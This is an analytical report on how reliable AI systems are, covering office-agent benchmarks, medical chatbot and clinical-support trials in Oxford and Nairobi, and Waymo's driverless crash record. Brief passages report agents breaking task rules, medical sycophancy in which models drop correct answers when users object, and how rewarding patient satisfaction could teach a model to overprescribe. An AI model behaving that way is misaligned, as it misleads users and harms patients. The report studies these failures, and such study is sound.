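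Their formula for consistent outcomes gives about 0.77 for Astra's three attempts in ShellBench. An agent with a 62.5% chance of success on each task, equal to Astra's single-attempt rate, would average about 0.38. So Astra is much more consistent than its single-attempt rate might suggest, although about a third of its 0.77 score comes from tasks it failed every time.

In the trials by Rabanser and colleagues, reliability lagged behind accuracy, and its four parts did not improve equally. Recent models broke fewer rules. Most models also coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, which is surprising because many did worse when only the wording changed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

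Customer-service agents most often broke the rule requiring them to charge or refund the correct amount. Such errors matter more when nobody reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as a person's assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of finishing *n* steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100.

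PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?* reports on an early test of office agents in a simulated software company. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of 175 tasks and took nearly 30 steps per task on average. A success rate of just over 95% per step would produce that completion rate. Some obstacles were as simple as closing a pop-up window.

The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of its steps would finish a 50-step task correctly only 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs three out of four mistakes, the figure rises to 78%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every task, but in the repeated trials most of the variation was between tasks, so an agent's failures can't all be random slips.

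METR's time horizon measures how success falls as tasks get longer. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

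A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with any job that takes a person less than 16 hours. At the horizon, half the attempts fail. METR's original study, from 2025, found that the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% one. To see what this implies, take an agent with a 50% horizon *h* of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. A curve of the type METR uses can be written as

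P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where *s* sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons require *s* to be about 0.86. On this curve, the agent reaches 90% only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and 99% on tasks of up to about a minute and a half. The last figure lies far beyond what the data can support, since a few ambiguous or faulty tasks would be enough to hide a success rate of 99%. Still, it explains how an agent can do some full-day projects and be undependable on short ones.

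If the agent instead had the same small chance in every minute of making a mistake that made it fail the task, its 80% horizon would be 97 minutes rather than 60. METR found a wider gap, as one would expect if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

### Why scores on professional work differ so much

The best published scores on professional tasks range from about 3% to over 70%. Much of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are and what the testers count as success.

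For *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, built a test from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed, typically over days or weeks. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Programs check each result against the expert's own or against fixed measurements. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that agents completed about one task in four.

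Newer models do better. On a later version with 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with full passes on 45.9% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra fourth with 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. Some of the rise since July probably comes from changes to the test or settings, because the same models scored lower on an earlier Snorkel AI list. Astra had 34.2% there, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 38.2%, compared with 43.4% on the new version. Developers may also have trained on the tasks, which are public.

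With partial credit, Gemini averaged 77.4% on the new version. If a full pass earns full credit, the tasks it didn't pass averaged about 58%. An employer might value that unfinished work highly or not at all, depending on how hard its faults are to find and fix.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often a client would accept the result. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reported its first results in October 2025. The best of six agents met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and no agent earned more than $1,810 out of a possible $143,991. *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on another professional benchmark, still cites the 2.5% figure, but companies have since replaced the models that produced it.

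GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, seemed to give the opposite result. According to *DAYJOB*, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At release, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

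Both results can be true. The GDPval tasks come with the materials a model needs and end in a single document or file. To win a comparison, the model's work only has to be better than one person's, which may also have faults. The freelance client has a fixed standard, and many of the projects, such as making a game, need a set of files that work together.

Requiring every detail to be right lowers scores further. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark with tasks based on projects that span several weeks and include thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. If an agent has a 94% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 61% of the time when there are eight and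 less than 5% of the time when there are 50.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the work at least equal to a professional's | about 71% (December 2025) |
| ShellBench | The answer meets every criterion | 62.5% (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | The work passes every automatic check | 45.9% (late 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | The answer meets every criterion | 3% (2026) |
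| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the project | 2.5% (October 2025) |

Low scores also persist because researchers replace tests that have become easy. Some agents now do better than the human baseline on OSWorld. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 longer workflows, and the highest score on Snorkel AI's list is 44%. Koc and colleagues don't report how many people would pass ShellBench under the same rule, so we can't tell from the 62.5% score whether Astra is less dependable than a human assistant.

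### Where the failures come from

One possible cause of this inconsistency is the model's random choice of words, which can lead an agent to take different steps in two attempts at the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed that randomness from three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose for two of them, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Randomness also helps an agent try something else when a method fails. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

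Unclear instructions had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grading program would check, without giving away the solution. They then tested a variant in which, after a failure, a simulated user told the agent what it had misunderstood and let it try again, up to five times.

| Share of tasks that succeed three times out of three | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
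|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Original, with retries after "failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, with retries after an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Better training data wouldn't show which of several reasonable interpretations of a task a particular user has in mind, but developers can train agents to ask. The experiment probably overstates how much asking would help, because the simulated user had access to the grading results. A real user often doesn't know what is wrong with a piece of work until much later. Even with explanations, each of the three agents still failed to dependably complete about 30% or more of the tasks.

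The choice of harness made little difference in ShellBench but a large one in MacAgentBench. In ShellBench, the five harnesses averaged between 42.9% and 45.2%, while the models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. In MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks on the first try in OpenClaw but only 39.2% when it had to work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The results differ because all five ShellBench harnesses give a model files and commands to work with, which the screenshot agent lacked.

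OpenClaw also comes with written recipes for common tasks. On tasks that matched a recipe, Claude with OpenClaw succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks with no recipe, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it. The recipes helped because a person had worked out a correct method for the job and written it down.

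An average can also hide failures that depend on the particular pairing of model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of ShellBench attempts in a harness called Pi but only 38.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where 19% of its attempts left no files. On the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it didn't name its sources in eight of nine attempts with OpenAI's Codex, compared with one of nine with OpenClaw. The model had the same training in both harnesses, so its training data can't explain the difference.

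Missing training data is a more plausible cause when an agent fails at a task every time. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 72,342 benchmark tasks with employment in 1,016 American occupations. They found that agent development concentrates on programming, while most people and money are in other kinds of work. If developers also train mainly on programming, agents will have had little practice at tasks such as preparing a freight claim. That gap in experience would be closer to Sutton's complaint than to Brette's. But the study measures what developers test, not what their training data contains, and some tasks that agents always fail may have faulty criteria.

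AI agents fail at many tasks even though current models have the abilities required. *JobBench* (2026), a set of 130 tasks from 35 occupations, reports that agents met 95.4% of its grading criteria at least once across pooled runs from different agents. No single agent did so well, so the pooled figure doesn't measure the reliability of any one of them. The result suggests that current models can meet nearly all the requirements individually but have difficulty meeting them all in one piece of work.

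The errors of strong models fit this. According to The Decoder, weaker models on AA-Briefcase overlooked relevant files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Reading more doesn't necessarily help. The models in ShellBench read 61% more text from files in Claude Code than they did on average, yet Claude Code had the lowest average pass rate of the five harnesses. But a harness also changes a model's instructions and tools, so the extra reading may still have helped.

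On long jobs, an agent can also lose information it has already found. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses shorten the record of earlier work when it gets too long, which may remove a detail the agent needs later. None of these tests measures how many failures this causes.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index. According to Futurism, he said in 2025 that agents lack long-term memory and can't keep learning from experience. Sutton makes the same criticism of language models.

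Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried a partial remedy that leaves the model's weights unchanged. After an agent had attempted a task several times with clarified instructions, a program compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan for the next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%, perhaps because it often worked by writing code, whose effects were hard for the program to detect. The program was also given the true result of each attempt, which someone would have to supply in an office.

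## Medical advice: the model alone and the model with a patient

Doctors often don't find out how a patient's treatment turned out. A patient who never comes back may have recovered, gone elsewhere or died, and the clinic's notes look the same in each case. Medical text therefore contains much more about what doctors thought and did than about what happened to patients afterwards. Some of it is also out of date or wrong, so medicine is a good place to look for the effects of flawed training data.

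*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

A group led by the University of Oxford ran the largest test of such use. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten accounts of people with everyday symptoms and revised each one until they agreed on the right next step, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

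Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each talked to one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the NHS, Britain's public health service.

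Participants imagined being the patient, chose a next step, and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the control group's percentages.

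| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% or less | 44.2% or less |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |
| GPT-4o as the patient, using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Given the whole case, all three models named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time, which is evidence against the claim that contradictory training text keeps a model from learning medicine. They were much worse at judging how urgently someone needed help. GPT-4o chose the right next step in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

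The comparison somewhat favors the models. The scoring didn't penalize wrong suggestions, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models alone also worked from a complete account written by doctors, which no patient would supply. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, raised a similar objection in comments to heise online. But neither point explains why people with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than people without one, since both groups were scored the same way.

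### Where the right answer got lost

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition to participants in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases. The average was about 69%, which is 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was lower by at least a further 34 points.

A participant who copied down everything the model suggested would have scored about 69%, well above the control group. But the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

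Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

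The models made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, it advised someone in Britain to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Doctors interview people because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a system that advises the public has to do the same, so patients don't deserve most of the blame. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had resident physicians and language models question the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case. The physicians correctly diagnosed 48% of the cases and the models 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer turns. Since both groups questioned the same patient, the difference came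 from the questions they asked and how they interpreted the answers.

Exam scores did little to predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

The simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right next step either all ten times or never, whereas real people's answers varied. Real people were no more likely to name the condition correctly in scenarios where simulated patients did so often. This is also a reason to be cautious about *MedRoundsQA*, more about its percentages than about its comparison of doctors with models.

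### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by a supervised year. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's work during the visit.

The tool avoids the first loss in the Oxford conversations because the clinician doesn't have to think of a question. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may read, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version worked only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

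*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

Those are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. The doctors who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error, which makes the absolute rates less trustworthy than the difference between the groups. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study, and OpenAI selected the raters.

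The benefit depended on how the tool was deployed as well as on the model. During the first weeks, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then made the software more reliable and encouraged clinicians to use it. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

Most of these measurements concern the quality of decisions. Korom and colleagues also phoned patients after about a week to ask whether they felt better. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% did not, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

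*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a case as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

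Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were divided differently among the clinics. At one clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool treated 329 of the 353 patients.

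The result therefore doesn't establish a benefit or rule out a modest one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or to the treatment of high blood pressure. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool may help more in clinics without them.

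The second loss in the Oxford study, in which people received good suggestions but did not use them well, also occurred in Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 model responses that had produced red warnings. The experts rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's choice to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because these users were trained professionals, better medical knowledge alone would not prevent this loss.

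A few important diagnoses would barely change a failure rate of 2%, so an average can hide them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the AI tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says the child "would have just gone home" without it. This one case can't show how often the tool helps.

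### Which failures come from the training data

The clearest candidates for errors caused by flawed training data involve local conditions. Agweyu and colleagues point out that most medical training data comes from rich countries, so a model may misjudge which diseases are common in Kenya and which treatments a clinic can offer. To address this, Penda added a summary of relevant guidelines to the model's instructions. Some clinicians still found the advice inconsistent with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure, and others asked for more information about locally available drugs.

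Not every complaint of this kind points to flawed training data. One clinician reported that the tool flagged injections as a mistake even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. The relevant fact was in the prompt, but the model failed to use it.

Thin coverage in the training data is another possible cause. Clinicians rated ChatGPT-5.0's answers about peripheral nerve stimulation, a pain treatment that uses an implanted device. They gave good marks to its general explanations and its answers about risks, but lower and less consistent marks to its answers about how doctors implant the device. *Quality of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Common Patient Questions About Peripheral Nerve Stimulation* attributes this to a lack of detailed material online, which is plausible, but nobody examined the training data to check.

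Some of what doctors know is never written down. Njeri's tool could use the whoosh only because she had a stethoscope and knew what to listen for. The skill of interviewing patients may also go unwritten. A real patient starts with a muddled account, and the doctor has to pick out the relevant symptoms, which a textbook case has already done. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical benchmarks for starting after somebody has put the problem into words. If training text has the same bias, models will have been trained on many solved cases but few good first conversations. This would help explain the results of *MedRoundsQA*, though no experiment has yet tested it. The explanation is closer to Sutton's complaint than to Brette's.

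Sutton's remedy is to learn from outcomes, but the Nairobi studies show how difficult that is in ordinary medicine. Most patients get better whatever the clinician does, many don't answer follow-up calls, and serious harm is so rare that it provides little evidence about any single decision.

Outcomes that are easy to record can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Apparently many people wanted a prescription and were satisfied when they got one. If developers rewarded a model when patients didn't go elsewhere, it could learn to prescribe unnecessary drugs. These records are grounded data because they come from what patients did, but they measure satisfaction better than health.

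In the Oxford study, the models could usually name the illness when they had the facts. Their largest failures were not getting those facts from the patient and mixing good suggestions with bad ones. These failures have little to do with false statements in the training data, and post-training might change both behaviors without any correction to the medical literature.

Post-training can also introduce faults. A model may give a correct medical answer and then withdraw it when the user objects with a false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) calls this medical sycophancy. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

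### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The Oxford and Nairobi trials used models that companies have since replaced several times. GPT-4o dates from 2024, before the reasoning models that now lead most tests. OpenAI reports that its models' performance on HealthBench, its own test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. o3 is now old too. Penda judged reasoning models more capable on difficult questions but chose GPT-4o because clinicians needed feedback before they moved on.

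Later models do well when someone has organised the information first. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* describes both models' explanations of back-pain cases as highly reliable when the inputs are structured. It adds that diagnosing back pain depends heavily on physical examination and scans, which a text-only model can't perform.

Judging urgency was still a problem in 2026, even when no patient was involved. In January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for consumers' health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 sets of conditions. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. In some cases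 of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

Medical textbooks cover ketoacidosis, so gaps in the training data are unlikely to explain the failures. The system's recommendations in borderline cases also shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. Clinicians wrote these cases to stress the system, so 52% isn't its failure rate for ordinary users.

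Users may not notice if a newer model gives better answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality and scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. The laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The groups were very small, but the result fits the Oxford participants' difficulty in choosing between good and bad suggestions.

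None of these later tests had people use a new model and then decide what to do, so they can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asks better questions could help users a great deal, while more medical knowledge alone would only improve a score that was already 95% in the Oxford scenarios.

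## Driverless taxis: a system trained on records of the road

Driving is a good test of what an AI system can do when it learns from grounded data, because a collision is hard to miss, whereas a clinic often can't tell whether its advice helped. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the longest published American record of driving with nobody at the wheel.

### What the cars learn from, and what else keeps them safe

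Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The recordings show what surrounded the car and what everyone did next. If the software predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, the recording shows where the cyclist actually went, so checking the prediction doesn't depend on what people have written about cyclists. Waymo also uses simulation, where it can replay a recorded scene with changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out earlier.

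This is closer to what Sutton asks for than a text corpus is, but a Waymo car doesn't learn from its own mistakes as it drives. Engineers study what went wrong, change the software and send a new version to the whole fleet.

The training is only one reason the cars are dependable. They drive in areas that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo can close a road to its cars or suspend service in bad weather. The sensors overlap, so one can detect what another misses. When the software has low confidence about what to do, the car can stop and request guidance from remote staff, who advise but do not steer. Waymo tests each software version against safety criteria before releasing it.

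Grounded data didn't produce the same results for every company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates per mile in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers. Cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed, crashed significantly more often than those drivers. Both companies had recordings of the city's streets, so having them can't by itself explain Waymo's better result. The comparison is early, based on about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

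### The record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places, and it counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
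|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 instead of an expected 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. These include those in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo often can't prevent.

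Waymo's own researchers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Waymo employees, applied an early version of it to 7.1 million miles of driving. But the papers behind the method have passed peer review, and the crash reports are public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury.

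To build the human benchmark, Waymo takes these steps:

1. It collects police crash records and estimates of total miles driven for the counties where it operates.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.

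The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Waymo does this because its own rate also counts vehicles. American police reports list 1.8 vehicles per crash on average, so a benchmark that counted crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

Without the fourth step, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The other rows don't include this correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are. Other choices could favour Waymo. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and when a crash may have caused a serious injury but Waymo can't obtain the police report, Waymo marks the severity as unknown.

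The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted a benchmark based on a safe driver, since beating people at their worst would prove little. It now says it can't calculate a crash rate for safe drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The closest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

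People outside Waymo have also examined the evidence. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but because it doesn't use mileage, they don't show how often crashes happen.

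The difference in injury crashes is large enough to remain convincing despite most of these objections, at least on ordinary streets in the five cities. It can't be extended to other kinds of driving because, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out, the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The comparison also leaves out dangerous or illegal driving that doesn't cause a crash, which makes up most of the faults regulators have investigated since 2025.

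### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to compare death rates. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and that trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

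(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A system that has never failed in *n* trials may still have a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, a 95% upper bound often called the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

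That would show only that the cars are no worse than people. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths, a test would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Waymo has collected its miles mostly by carrying passengers, so members of the public have been part of the test.

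Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the RAND figure, so even a record with no deaths would not meet that standard. At the human rate, that distance would produce about three deaths. Serious injuries provide better evidence because they are more common. With three serious crashes, the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers.

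The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. In late 2025 its fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, so a version that ran for ten weeks would cover 20 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound for that version would still be 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate. The total record is evidence that a new version is safe only if that version resembles the old ones.

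An AI benchmark with 100 tasks is a tiny sample by comparison. An agent that completes all 100 might still fail up to 3% of the time, or 30 times in 1,000 jobs. If it fails one task, that upper bound rises to about 4.7%. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 jobs would take 3,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the jobs its user wants done. Repeated attempts at the same tasks, such as those in ShellBench, measure consistency but don't add new situations.

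Waymo's injury rate works out to about one crash per 300,000 five-mile rides. No ordinary benchmark could establish that an office agent fails that rarely, even if it did.

### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that by 5 December 2025, the Austin school district had counted 20 cases that school year in which a Waymo car passed such a bus, and Atlanta's schools had counted six. In one case a student was still in the road, but none of the cases caused a collision, so none appears in the crash rates.

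Waymo recalled the software in all 3,067 of its driverless cars. Such a recall can be an update sent over the air. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software version released in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way.

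Missing data is therefore an unlikely cause of this fault. The cars recognised the bus and began to respond correctly, then gave priority to the wrong rule. Waymo's engineers changed the order of priority and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. More recordings of school buses might have exposed the mistake sooner, but they wouldn't by themselves have determined which rule took priority.

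The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) gives Atlanta's count from May, before that release. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while investigating an increase in such events, which suggests that some had happened earlier.

The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus coming the other way. It sent the right question to remote staff, who were meant to catch the software's mistakes: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the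 bus.

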